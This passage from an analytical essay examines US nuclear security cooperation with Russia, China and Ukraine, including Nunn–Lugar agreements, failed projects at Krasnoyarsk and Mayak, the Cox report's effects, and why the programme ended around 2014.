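Negative guidance also suits expert partners, because they have to come up with the proposals. The Russians had designed thousands of warheads, so a short answer could save them a lot of work. A less experienced country would need many more answers and would learn more from each one.

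In the TOBOS project, Russia built its own container-monitoring system with American help, and the two countries shared no computer code. The Russians wrote the software themselves, so they did not have to search it for hidden functions. The Americans did not have to worry that the Russians would study American code for weaknesses to exploit at American sites. But the donor pays for a system it cannot fully check and has to take the recipient's word that it works.

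The model storage system at Arzamas-16 followed a similar division of labour. The Russian automatics institute VNIIA later adapted gamma-ray equipment to identify the type and amount of nuclear material in a storage container while protecting secret data. A detailed gamma-ray spectrum of a warhead can reveal classified facts about its design, but an instrument like this can hide the spectrum and show the inspector only a result.

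None of this care was necessary with the first equipment the United States gave Russia under Nunn–Lugar. It included Kevlar blankets to protect warheads in transit and improvements to the railcars that carried them. A blanket stops bullets and fragments whatever is underneath it, so the Russians could use one without telling the Americans anything about their warheads, and they could see that it contained no switch. In Ding's terms, blankets and railcars were simple technology, which can move between countries with little trust, while the joint safety work that came later was complex.

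### The Chinese request for locks

The United States had a similar opportunity with China. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes more than twenty years of contact between Los Alamos and Chinese nuclear scientists. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai with close ties to the weapons programme, arranged much of it. In 1982 he got Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, into China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur, which no Westerner had visited before. Agnew walked through the tunnels and took home rock samples for Los Alamos to analyse. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links.

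Agnew passed the request to Washington, where Energy Department officials refused it, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. That argument was weak in China's case. The treaty recognizes countries that tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers, and China had tested one in 1964. The treaty also forbids giving anyone a nuclear weapon or control over one, but a lock for China to use on its own weapons would have given it neither. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

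The visits continued, and both sides used them to learn about each other's weapons programmes. When an American group visited Lop Nur in 1990, three of its five members worked in foreign intelligence analysis. Hecker made his first trip to China in early 1994 because he feared its nuclear material might be as poorly guarded as Russia's. He found safety and security practices lax or non-existent at one civilian institute.

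That May, Hecker and his colleagues wrote a paper for Charles Curtis, the under secretary of energy who had just backed the laboratories' work in Russia. They concluded that China had built its warheads mainly to be reliable and depended on careful handling to keep them safe. The warheads did not appear to be one-point safe or to use insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to set off by accident. Hecker recommended that cooperation start with basic science and include weapons safety, in which the Chinese had shown particular interest.

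Another visit in October 1994 showed why an American official might hesitate to share safety methods. Scientists at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs Chinese warheads, told Hecker's group that they needed a few more nuclear tests for safety improvements. China carried out a test that same week, though Hecker did not know it then. He now cites research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, who found that this test demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads, which later enabled China to put several on one missile. China also claimed to have demonstrated insensitive explosive in a test in July 1996. The same series of tests therefore produced both safer and more capable warheads, and a foreign adviser who helped make the warheads safer might well have helped make them more capable.

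The State Department approved laboratory contacts in July 1994 but limited them to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and safeguarding nuclear material, under the supervision of officials from six government bodies. Hecker wanted the freedom his laboratory had in Russia, but most of Washington worried about Chinese spying and possible Chinese help for the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. As a result, Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with China's weapons scientists. The United States and China began joint projects in 1997 and held a week-long demonstration in Beijing in June 1998 of equipment for protecting nuclear material. The laboratories hoped that cooperation in broader scientific fields would build enough trust to discuss warhead safety later. This was Ding's step 4 in practice, but they ran out of time to try it.

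### How the Cox report closed the channel

In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology. That October it widened its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information on the W-88, a submarine missile warhead, and some information on six other American warheads. The committee concluded in January 1999 that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American weapons.

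In March The New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors later charged him with moving large amounts of restricted data to an easily accessible computer, but never with spying. He was in solitary confinement until he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologized to him. The newspaper later admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker still calls Lee's security violations egregious.

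Scholars at Stanford University found errors and unwarranted conclusions in the committee's report. A more balanced assessment came from a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reported to the director of the CIA. It concluded that China had obtained secret information by spying, and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. The panel thought China had probably used the information to guide its own designs rather than to copy American warheads. It urged the government not to abandon scientific contacts without first assessing their value, including for the safety and control of weapons.

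Washington ignored that advice. American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged contacts with Chinese weapons scientists, and the Chinese government broke off all contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years. Hecker's account does not link the W-88 information to the joint projects, which began two years after the informant appeared. As a former Los Alamos director who had proposed the cooperation, Hecker had reason to defend it, but nobody has since proved the accusations of Chinese spying at Los Alamos.

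### What China asked for afterwards

By January 2004 relations had improved, and Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons academy, told Hecker that he wanted to resume cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, who was responsible for China's nuclear weapons research, made this conditional on a senior American official stating in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, found colleagues willing to say that it had been legal but could not persuade them to say that it had been beneficial.

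The wording mattered to the Chinese because the accusations had also hurt them at home. The public had come to believe that the country's celebrated weapons pioneers owed their success to theft, and even some of the pioneers' families and friends seemed to agree. Brooks eventually said the Chinese would just have to get over it. Neither President George W. Bush's administration nor President Obama's would write the sentence, and the weapons laboratories never resumed direct contact.

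Work with Chinese civilian institutes did resume. Before the 2008 Olympics the two countries improved protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive material near the venues, and a joint training centre for nuclear security opened outside Beijing in 2016. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes unofficial workshops that Stanford University ran with Chinese nuclear experts, on topics including security against nuclear and radiological terrorism. Officials have since withdrawn again because of strategic competition, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, although experts from both countries met at the training centre in July 2026.

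### How far four cases can support the theory

Only three of Ding's cases can show whether trust matters, because the Soviet locks were simple enough to share without it. Of these three countries, only Russia received help, and it also had the closest technical ties to the United States. A random choice among the three would have been Russia a third of the time, so the argument depends on what happened within each case.

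The collapse of the Soviet Union left a poor and friendlier government in charge of a huge arsenal, gave Washington a strong reason to help, and made Russian institutes eager for partners. Ding argues that the collapse alone does not explain the cooperation on complex safety technology, which came only after scientists had built trust through other joint work. The dates support him. American fear of loose warheads peaked in 1991 and 1992, yet Washington then provided blankets and railcars and refused to let the laboratories discuss warhead safety. It signed the exchange agreement in December 1994, after Russia had brought the tactical weapons home and the laboratories had done more than two years of joint physics. The two countries' weapons scientists had first worked together in 1988, while the Soviet Union still existed.

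But the timing has other possible explanations. A new American administration took office in 1993, and agreements about warheads take longer to negotiate than orders for blankets. The Soviet collapse was probably necessary for the exchange, but earlier cooperation better explains how the two sides managed it.

China had growing technical ties but no collapse. Hecker expected turmoil in its nuclear complex like Russia's and saw none, so China fits the explanation based on the collapse about as well as it fits Ding's. Hecker's account also suggests that politics in Washington was a large part of the cause. Officials refused the locks in 1982, kept the laboratories away from weapons scientists after 1994, and would not call the old cooperation beneficial after 2004, while scientists on both sides were asking to do more. Ding could correctly answer that the ties were much weaker than those with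 Russia, but they were weak partly because Washington had limited them. If a lack of trust explains the refusal, we still need to explain why Washington would not let trust develop.

Pakistan is better evidence that fear of an accident or theft is not enough to make a country share safety technology. American officials were very worried about Pakistan's weapons and still withheld the locks that prevent unauthorized use. But the Nonproliferation Treaty was a real obstacle to sharing them, and Pakistan did not want to depend on an American device.

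Russia and China also differed in how much they could learn from the Americans. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, but China only about 45. Hecker says that the Americans worked with the Russians as peers, whereas China "would clearly have more to learn". So an official who trusted Russian and Chinese scientists equally could still have decided to help only the Russians.

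Tacit knowledge makes this worry more serious. Hecker thinks that China was less interested in particular American secrets than in how American laboratories worked, because research methods stay useful after individual secrets go out of date. Scientists who returned to China from American institutions brought back habits such as checking computer codes against experiments. If he is right, the friendly scientific exchange that Ding sees as the way to build trust could strengthen a rival's weapons programme even if nobody reveals a classified fact. Hecker still favours cooperation, pointing out that after 1999 China built a modern weapons laboratory without American help, and the United States lost one of its few ways of seeing what happened there.

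The United States was also the donor in all four cases, so it is hard to tell a general rule from American habits. Russia and China are a possible comparison, because their weapons institutes began working together in 1992 after decades of separation. Hecker's 1994 paper suggested, only as an opinion, that Russia might already have helped China with permissive action links. If so, former rivals shared a complex technology with little time to rebuild trust, which would count against Ding. But Hecker's later review of Russian publications found that the two countries had worked mainly on weapons-related science, not on safety and security.

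## Writing the agreements and checking the spending

The Kevlar blankets and the railcar improvements went to Russia under the umbrella agreement of June 1992. *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (2023) reprints the text, where SSD stands for "safe, secure dismantlement", an early name for the programme. The agreement has only fourteen articles. Separate implementing agreements between the Defense Department and a Russian ministry set out the details of each project, and the umbrella agreement overrode them where they conflicted. The National Research Council's *Strengthening Long-Term Nuclear Security* (2006) shows that the later agreement on guarding nuclear material also came under the umbrella agreement.

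### What Russia accepted in 1992

Russia took on these main duties:

- not to sue the United States, its contractors or their staff if the work damaged Russian property or killed or injured Russian personnel, and to take responsibility for claims by third parties;
- not to tax the work, and to let equipment in without licences, customs duties or inspections;
- to give American government employees the same legal immunity as an embassy's administrative staff;
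- not to hand the aid to anyone else, or use it for another purpose, without written American consent;
- to let American officials examine how it used the aid, on site if possible, and inspect the records until three years after the agreement ended.

These terms had practical reasons. American companies were going to cut up missiles that ran on toxic fuel, in a country whose legal system was new. A 20 percent Russian tax on the work would have sent $20 million of every $100 million from Congress to the Russian treasury, which the programme's sponsors could hardly have defended.

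But the terms favored the United States. Seven of the fourteen articles put duties on Russia alone, and none put duties on the United States alone. Even the aid depended on Congress providing the money. If an American contractor's crane had dropped a missile and killed Russian soldiers, Moscow could not have claimed damages from the contractor, however careless the operator was. Either country could cancel the agreement with 90 days' notice, but Russia's duties on liability, taxes and immunity would continue indefinitely.

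Russia had little bargaining power in 1992, when it was struggling to pay its bomb designers. Twenty years later it was paying for much of the dismantling itself, and it declined to renew the agreement, which expired in 2013. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Moscow explained that the arrangement was "not consistent with our ideas" about the form and basis of cooperation. That is vague, but Russia was most likely objecting to the articles on liability and immunity, which treated it as a recipient of aid and not as an equal.

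The inspection clause was weaker than it looked because it covered only what the Americans had provided. They could check a fuel container they had supplied but had no right to check a Russian fuel tank. Both governments also had to agree on a procedure. For missile projects in Russia, the Americans had to give 30 days' written notice and could carry out at most three audits a year, at no more than two sites at once. *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002), the Department of Defense Inspector General's audit of a failed project, describes these limits.

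### One missile field, from agreement to payment

The missile field at Pervomaysk, in southern Ukraine, was much easier to check. It held 40 SS-19 missiles with six warheads each and 46 SS-24 missiles with ten each, or about 700 warheads. The missile numbers come from the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. The Pentagon's press service reported 176 missiles at the base, but that was the total for all of Ukraine.

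1. In May 1992 Ukraine agreed to send its warheads to Russia, but then hesitated. In January 1994 it accepted security assurances, compensation for the nuclear material in the weapons, and financial assistance, according to the Arms Control Association, an American policy group.
2. In March 1994 the Ukrainians removed the six warheads from an SS-19 silo.
3. In March 1995 they removed the missile.
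4. On 5 January 1996 the American, Russian and Ukrainian defence ministers turned three keys and blew up the silo.
5. In June 1996 the three ministers returned to plant sunflowers.

In *Reaping Wheat, Not War in Central Ukraine*, Kozaryn (1996) gives the dates for the silo and writes that William Perry, the US Secretary of Defense, attended each of the first two removals. The Moscow Times' *Perry Watches Ukraine Disarm* describes him looking into a silo that held a different missile, an SS-24, after crews had removed its ten warheads. The ceremonies may therefore have marked progress across the whole missile field more than at any single silo.

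The Defense Department gave the former Soviet states goods and services rather than funds, as GAO explained in 1994, so the Ukrainian government did not receive the money for this work. The department hired American companies, with Bechtel managing the destruction of the SS-19 silos and Morrison Knudsen dealing with the missiles. The United States also sent tanks to hold 2,200 tonnes of missile fuel, and in 1997 Ukraine agreed to destroy its SS-24s as well, using $47 million of Nunn–Lugar money, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Some of the aid paid for housing for former missile officers at Pervomaysk. RFE/RL's *Inside The Program To Dismantle Ukraine's Nuclear Weapons* reports that Lugar later recalled housing was sometimes part of the bargain. Workers blew up the last SS-24 silo near the town on 30 October 2001.

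American officials could see the results of each stage without Ukraine having to reveal how a warhead worked. A silo that had been blown up would also be hard to reuse. But the Americans at Pervomaysk could not see what Russia did with the warheads after they crossed the border, and 19 of Ukraine's SS-19 missiles went back into use in Russia.

The aid also mattered more in Ukraine than in Russia, and Ukraine had a reason to use it because it could not do the job alone. GAO judged in 1994 that the aid was crucial to dismantling in Ukraine and Kazakhstan, but that American officials had probably overstated its effect in Russia, which could meet its treaty obligations to destroy launchers without it.

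### Three ways of paying

Most of the Defense Department's money went to American contractors, as at Pervomaysk. The department could also have paid a fixed price for a finished result, or hired Russian institutes directly as the laboratories did. Los Alamos combined these two methods by paying its Russian partners only for completed work.

| | American contractors | Fixed price for a result | Contracts with Russian institutes |
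|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow to start | Depends on the seller | Fast for small projects |
| Who pays if costs rise | Usually the United States | The seller | Little at stake in a small contract |
| Local commitment | Weak, since Russians had little of their own invested | Stronger if the seller is local | Strong, since the institute earns the money and keeps the system |

Using American contractors meant that no Russian official handled the cash, but it added steps. For one plant in Siberia, the department needed separate contracts for construction, shipping the equipment and logistical support. Congress had asked for American technology and technicians to be used as far as feasible, which probably slowed spending. The government programme for protecting nuclear material followed this preference and spent its money much more slowly than the laboratories, which could buy Russian goods.

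The preference for American firms cannot explain the whole gap, because Moscow was also refusing the government programme access to its most important sites. Spending could also speed up while the department kept hiring American firms. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1995 audit, found that spending across the whole Defense Department programme had tripled in 11 months, and that contractors had done more work than the spending figures showed.

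Fixed prices protect the buyer from rising costs but can leave it knowing less about the work. The Defense Department tracked large security contracts at Russian warhead sites by comparing the value of finished work with its cost. If a company has spent $6 million to finish half of a $10 million job, the whole job is on track to cost $12 million. The Energy Department did not make this comparison on its fixed-price contracts, since the seller would have to cover the extra $2 million. But a seller who is losing money may do poor work or stop, and GAO noted that by 2007 the Energy Department was asking for more frequent reports.

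Direct contracts with Russian institutes had the best record on speed and commitment, but they were mostly small. Nobody tested whether an institute could manage a building that cost several hundred million dollars.

### Seeing what the money bought

American officials had to show Congress what they were paying for, but Russia was most reluctant to open the sites that most needed protection. A 2003 GAO audit, also titled *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, reported that Russian ministries had often denied Americans access to key nuclear and biological sites. Four years later, two sites with vast amounts of nuclear material were still closed to the Energy Department.

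The two governments came closest to a detailed compromise over a storage building at Mayak, the plutonium complex. The Defense Department was paying for the building, which was to hold plutonium and highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads. American negotiators wanted to confirm that the material came from warheads, was secure, and would never go back into weapons. The draft agreement, described in GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999), allowed Americans to visit six times a year and download data from the sensors that tracked each container. Once a year they could pick up to 120 storage shafts at random, check the containers' tags against the records, and scan one container from each shaft.

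The 120 shafts were about 4 percent of the 3,000 and could hold almost two tonnes of plutonium. Each could hold roughly 16 kilograms, enough for two bombs. If someone emptied a single shaft, a year's sampling would have only a 4 percent chance of including it. The inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one empty shaft only if someone had emptied about 73, removing more than a tonne. Sampling was therefore a reasonable way to detect a government taking plutonium back in bulk, but a poor way to detect a thief. The sensor data and two joint inventories a year were a better defence against small losses.

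The negotiators could not agree on how to prove that the plutonium came from warheads. Russia would let Americans confirm that it was weapons-grade, and offered written pledges about its origin. It would not let them measure the shape of the pieces, which is part of a warhead's design, and it planned to reshape them all before they reached Mayak. The Americans asked to take measurements at the plant where the reshaping would happen. Russia refused, partly because of the secrets involved and partly because the United States was not paying for anything there. Defense officials then planned to make the measurements a condition of any help with preparing and packing the plutonium, which they expected to cost $223 million for the first 50 tonnes. But the White House's National Security Council later dropped the demand for proof of origin and required only that the plutonium be confirmed as weapons-grade,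 which was easier to test.

Congress had tried to force an agreement by blocking the 1998 funds until the two countries reached one "incorporating the principle of transparency". In August 1999 the Secretary of Defense notified Congress that they had. Because the law required agreement only on a principle, officials could release the money before the details were settled. By November 2003, after 17 rounds of talks, the detailed agreement was still unfinished and the building was almost complete.

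### The fuel plant at Krasnoyarsk

Russia asked for help in disposing of 30,000 tonnes of heptyl, a toxic liquid fuel, so that it could scrap the missiles that used the fuel. The Defense Department first agreed to supply incinerators and tank railcars. In 1994 it decided to pay for a plant that would turn the heptyl into commercial products, and in April 1995 it hired Thiokol, an American company, to build one at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The plant was supposed to start working by the end of 1997. It was nearly ready in early 2002, when American officials learned that there was almost no heptyl left for it to process because Russia had been using the fuel to launch space rockets.

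By July 2002 the United States had spent $95.5 million on this plant and on designing a second one for oxidizer, the chemical that burns with the fuel. It had spent at least $41.7 million more on railcars, containers and transport, and was paying more than $197,000 a month to maintain and guard the idle plant. Defense officials thought the valuable parts might sell for about $3 million. Meanwhile, Russia had earned money from launches that used fuel the United States had paid to move.

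No agreement required Russia to deliver the heptyl. The fuel belonged to the Ministry of Defence, not to the Russian Aviation and Space Agency, which was the Russian partner in the project. The ministry sold it to a rocket manufacturer while repeatedly asking when the plant would be finished. The space agency's project manager said he first learned of the sale in December 2001. He assigned 75 percent of the blame for not telling the Americans to the ministry and 25 percent to his own agency. The auditors did not ask the ministry for its account.

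In its official letter of explanation, the space agency wrote that the Ministry of Defence's storage tanks were full by the mid-1990s, that the American plant was late, and that from 1996 officials had cleaned the old fuel for use in commercial launches. This is only partly convincing, because one of the agency's directors, who had signed the letter, later said that the delay made little difference to the decision, and a late plant does not explain five years of silence. The launches from 1995 to June 2002 used 12,500 tonnes, less than half the original stock. Engine tests may have used much of the rest.

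American inspectors had visited three times, in 1996, 1998 and 1999, and compared the serial numbers on the fuel containers with a list. They had neither the equipment nor the training to open the containers safely, so Russian officials told them what was inside. The inspectors had no right to see the railway records or the tank farms, and officials at the Pentagon's policy office said they had never sought the right to measure the heptyl.

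### The storage building at Mayak

In 1992 Russian officials said a shortage of secure storage might slow the dismantling of warheads. American agencies could not confirm the shortage, but the Defense Department agreed to help design a storage building, and in 1993 to help build one. In 1996 the department told Congress it would pay no more than half the cost of storage for 50,000 containers, or about $275 million. Russia budgeted only about $45 million through 1999 and then said it could not contribute significant funds. In January 1999 the two governments agreed that the United States would pay up to $413 million for 25,000 containers, which tripled the American cost per container.

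Officials had planned for about two-thirds of the containers to hold uranium. But the American purchase of uranium from Russian warheads, agreed in February 1993, removed much of the need to store it. In July 2003 the Russian minister of atomic energy wrote that the building would receive 25 tonnes of plutonium and no uranium. That would fill about a quarter of it, and Russia planned to start withdrawing the plutonium later to use as reactor fuel. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Construction Projects* (2003) puts American spending by then at $372.8 million, including containers. Another 6,240 containers, made for a second wing that was never built, were in storage in Barstow, California.

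The building would have cost the United States about $25,000 per bomb's worth of material if filled as designed, with 34 tonnes of plutonium and 268 tonnes of uranium. With 25 tonnes of plutonium, the cost is about $119,000. That is still far less than the $1.5 million or more per bomb's worth at Building 116 in Moscow, so the building had some value even though it was a poor bargain. Defense officials were also considering ways to make room for plutonium that Russia had not declared surplus.

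The Pentagon first tried in 2002 to get a written commitment to fill the building. In January 2003 ministry officials replied that an amendment was unnecessary because the building was already 90 percent complete. They also said they could not promise any amount without agreement across the Russian government, and the Ministry of Defence held nearly 40 percent of the material. In June the Pentagon threatened to suspend its aid to the ministry. The minister answered that the title of the existing agreement, which mentioned storing material from destroyed weapons, already reflected Russia's responsibilities. The United States could have asked for much more in 1995, before it agreed to support construction.

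### The signs that officials missed

| Date | Sign | American response |
|---|---|---|
| December 1992 | Russian officials say that they will use about 3,000 tonnes of heptyl for space launches | Plan a plant for 30,000 tonnes |
| February 1993 | The United States agrees to buy warhead uranium | Keep a Mayak design that is mostly for uranium |
| September 1993 | The United States agrees to let Russia sell commercial space launches | Never list other uses of the fuel as a risk to the plant |
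| June 1999 | Inspections of the fuel containers stop when the umbrella agreement's extension calls for new procedures | Make no arrangements to discuss them until July 2002 |
| November 2000 | The Mayak project plan records that Russia will not store uranium there | Continue building, and seek a commitment in 2002 |

Some of these signs are clearer in hindsight. Russia's estimate of 3,000 tonnes was only a tenth of the stock, and its launches of heptyl-fuelled rockets had fallen from 34 in 1990 to 20 in 1992. The uranium deal is harder to excuse, since the same government signed it while planning the building. The programme's basic approach was to answer specific requests from recipients, according to its official history, *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan, 2014). This helped win cooperation but gave officials little reason to ask whether a request still made sense several years later.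 GAO had judged the department's oversight adequate in *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (June 2001), seven months before the heptyl problem came out.

A third project, a plant at Votkinsk for destroying solid-fuel rocket motors, failed in January 2003 when Russia stopped it. Residents had protested on environmental grounds, and Russia said it could not obtain the land. The United States had spent $99.7 million, and its project plans had not listed the land as a risk until 2002.

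The Defense Department had begun reviewing its projects with its Russian partners in July 2002, after the heptyl problem came out, and obtained written commitments for some of them. Congress barred the department from committing more than 40 percent of a construction project's cost before it had the permits to start building, unless the Secretary of Defense decided an exception was in the national interest. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005) found that management had improved, but that the department still had no system for evaluating finished projects and applying the lessons to new ones. The amended agreements set no penalty if Russia failed to use what it received, because the Pentagon's policy office thought adding one might do more harm than good.

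## Keeping the cooperation going for two decades, and how it ended

The cooperation continued despite the hundreds of millions of dollars spent on the fuel plant at Krasnoyarsk and the mostly empty store at Mayak. In 2012, ten years after American officials learned that the rocket fuel was gone, the United States still spent nearly $650 million on threat reduction work focused on Russia, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Uncooperative threat reduction* (2012). By the end of 2014 almost all of that work had stopped.

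### What kept it alive

Congress had to approve the money every year, and Nunn and Lugar defended it for two decades. After leaving the Senate, Nunn lobbied presidents as co-chair of the non-profit NTI. In August 2012 Lugar, in his last months as a senator, toured a missile-dismantling plant at Surovatikha, east of Moscow, and reported that several more missiles there were available to destroy.

The senators could protect the budget, but only Russians could let Americans into their sites, and this often depended on one official taking a risk. Roth's review of Hecker's book gives the example of Admiral Vladimir Kuroyedov, the commander of the Russian navy, who let American weapons specialists into the places where the navy stored its warheads. The navy limited how many could come and insisted on secrecy. Byron Gardner, who led the American side of the work, said his team was not allowed to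 tell even colleagues at the laboratories what it was doing, although none of the information was classified. He said Rose Gottemoeller, a senior Energy Department official, "moved mountains" to get Washington's approval.

The work also continued because both countries' specialists learned from it. The 1994 warhead safety exchange, which the two governments renewed for five years in 2000, produced more than 100 joint projects. In one, according to CISAC, the Americans explained that they used a common industrial solvent to remove explosive stuck to a warhead's metal parts, while others used mechanical methods. A Russian in the audience said, "you have just given us a gift!" CISAC also reports that the fire departments of Los Alamos and Sarov, the former Arzamas-16, visited each other. Wildfires have threatened both laboratories.

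Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, wrote in *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* (2015) that friendships between scientists had often given the two governments a back channel for solving problems. But that channel depended on particular people staying in their jobs, and by the 2000s many of those who had started the work were leaving.

Russian need mattered at least as much. *Russia to safeguard its own nuclear facilities without American help* (Ibragimova, 2015) quotes Andrei Baklitsky of the PIR Center, a Moscow research institute, as saying that in the 1990s Russia was so worried about nuclear material reaching the black market that it would accept help "on practically any terms". An arrangement that depends on one side's desperation is likely to run into trouble once that side is no longer desperate.

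### Terrorism and the Bratislava agreement

The attacks of 11 September 2001 gave the programme a new justification just as the old one was weakening. Cohen (2016) points out in *U.S. and Russia Must Cooperate to Prevent Nuclear Terrorism* that Osama bin Laden, whose organization carried out the attacks, considered nuclear terrorism against American civilians legitimate. Russia also faced violent separatists. Either government could now want the other's uranium locked up without implying that the other was collapsing.

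At a summit in Bratislava on 24 February 2005, Bush and Putin called nuclear terrorism one of the gravest threats facing their countries (*Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and President Vladimir V. Putin*, 2005). They put the US energy secretary, Samuel Bodman, and the head of Rosatom, the agency that had replaced Russia's ministry of atomic energy, in charge of a joint group. The group had to report its progress to them by 1 July and regularly after that, so officials who could previously leave a dispute unresolved for a year now had to explain the delay to their presidents.

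The presidents' statement promised a plan of work "through and beyond 2008" and a joint review that year. People often describe the agreement more strictly, as setting a 2008 deadline. The policy brief *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* (Roth, 2015), for example, says it included a commitment to finish all the security work by then. By July 2006, a joint statement published by the White House (2006) was reaffirming a "goal of completing nuclear security upgrades by the end of 2008", so the date had become a target, if not a binding one.

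The two countries largely met it. The U.S. Department of Energy reported in *U.S. And Russia Complete Nuclear Security Upgrades Under Bratislava Initiative*, a press release of 23 December 2008, that it had sped up the work by two years and would finish by the end of the month. The listed projects made up the "vast majority" of such work in Russia, and some that the two sides had added later would run until 2012. Roth calls this arguably the most successful period of the cooperation.

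But a target date also helped anyone in Moscow who wanted the Americans to leave, because it implied that the job would be finished by then. Russian experts later argued that the joint work had met all its objectives and left no scope for more. Many American experts thought that security needed constant improvement and that Russian sites were still vulnerable to theft by their own staff.

### From partner to recipient

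The Bratislava statement refers to improving security "in our two countries" and says that the facilities in both already met current requirements, which spared Putin from admitting a weakness. The American description of the accompanying plan, *U.S. and Russia Sign Bratislava Accord* (2005) from the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, lists "security upgrades of Russian nuclear facilities" but none in the United States. Nunn welcomed the summit, but in *Statement from Sam Nunn, Co-Chairman of the Nuclear Threat Initiative*, he insisted that Russia must be a full partner, "not simply a supplicant for funds".

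This was a change from the early years, when Russian scientists had designed the model storage system at Arzamas-16 and the Americans had paid for results. After the Energy Department took control from the laboratories in 1997, Washington managed more of the work through its own contracts and guidelines. Roth writes that Russian officials were too often not equal partners in planning security at their own facilities. CISAC blames the end of the warhead safety exchange in 2005 partly on Washington, which imposed more legal and bureaucratic requirements and wanted to use the exchange to promote arms control and transparency instead of safety. It also blames Moscow, which was increasingly unwilling to have American technicians at its sites.

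Russia was able to object because it was richer. On 10 October 2012 Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that the old agreement no longer suited a country whose "financial capabilities are now substantially bigger", and that Russia wanted "peer-to-peer collaboration". *Nuclear Disarmament Program's End Draws Near* (von Twickel, 2012) reports his remarks and the Foreign Ministry's estimate that the programme had brought Russia some $5 billion in twenty years. Moscow had shut down the local operations of USAID, the American development agency, nine days earlier, and had given UNICEF until the end of the year to finish its programmes there. It justified both decisions with the same argument it made about Nunn–Lugar, that Russia should now give aid rather than receive it, though Ryabkov denied any connection.

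Not everyone in the Russian government wanted to lose the money. A source in the Defence Ministry told the newspaper Kommersant that the state arms programme had no funds to replace it. Belfer Center (2012), citing the same kind of source, puts the amount at $300 million to $400 million a year. The day before Ryabkov spoke, about four thousand tonnes of conventional munitions had blown up at an army base in the Urals, and the newspaper Vedomosti remarked ironically that claims of self-sufficiency sounded good in light of the explosion. The people who ran the programme disagreed with those who spoke for the country, and the latter prevailed.

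The security service, now called the FSB, objected to the American visits because it regarded them as a chance to spy. By the 2000s Americans had visited nearly all of Russia's permanent warhead storage sites and most of the buildings that held weapons-usable material. According to a Kommersant report summarized by TASS, Moscow left partly to stop leaks of classified information. Alexander Khramchikhin, a Russian military analyst, dismissed the worry, saying that real secrets get out only through "treason or stupidity".

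Russians also complained that the visits were one-sided. Anatoly Dyakov, a Russian arms control researcher, said that Moscow had asked to see American facilities and that Washington had refused. The complaint is partly fair. Bunn agrees in *Steps for Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation* that more Americans went to Russian sites than the reverse, but notes that Russian experts had visited all the American weapons laboratories, the plant that assembles and takes apart warheads, and the sites that manage plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Russia seems to have minded the terms of the visits more than their number, because Americans came to inspect what they had paid for, while Russians came as guests.

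### Science for one side, security for the other

In the early 1990s the laboratories had offered the Russians cooperation in physics and used it to begin work on security, so each partner got something it wanted. That exchange weakened as Washington concentrated on security and lost interest in the other work. Hecker wrote in 2016 that the laboratories' work had already waned over the previous decade because the two countries' priorities had diverged.

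After 2014 the two governments no longer wanted any of the same cooperation. Washington said it was willing to continue joint security work but withheld approval for science and nuclear energy, while Moscow welcomed science and energy but no longer wanted security work inside its own nuclear complex. According to Hecker, Washington saw scientific cooperation as a favour to Moscow, and Moscow saw security cooperation as a favour to Washington. Each could therefore punish the other by withholding what it considered a concession, with little apparent harm to itself.

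In September 2013 the Energy Department and Rosatom had signed an agreement that might have restored the balance. It covered research on nuclear energy and listed laboratories that each country's scientists could use. The two countries had seven months to use it before Washington froze it, so it is hard to know how much it would have achieved. In a paper written in 2017 or later, Bunn says that Russia still regards American willingness to work on nuclear energy as the test of whether Washington is serious about cooperating.

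### Signs of decay before 2012

Anyone following the programme could have seen trouble coming long before the Ukraine crisis:

- **2003:** the Nuclear Cities Initiative, which had tried to bring civilian jobs to the closed cities, comes to an end because the governments cannot agree on liability for accidents.
- **February 2005:** Nunn names disputes over liability and access as obstacles that the Bratislava summit has left in place.
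- **2005:** the governments let the warhead safety exchange lapse.
- **June 2006:** they extend the umbrella agreement on the eve of its expiry. Russian officials have complained that its liability clause would protect even an American who caused damage deliberately, which an American official calls a Russian "interpretation". Ryabkov later says that Moscow considered leaving.
- **2006:** staff from several Russian sites tell American officials that they may not be able to maintain their new equipment without American help.
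- **2010:** Russia announces that it will leave the International Science and Technology Center, which paid weapons scientists for civilian research, after hinting at this for years. At the Nuclear Security Summit it says that each country should take responsibility for its own material.
- **August 2012:** Lugar tells reporters that Washington's draft of a new umbrella agreement is virtually identical to the old one.

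The account of the 2006 extension comes mainly from the Arms Control Association, and that of the 2012 draft from Collina's *Nunn-Lugar Program's Future Uncertain*.

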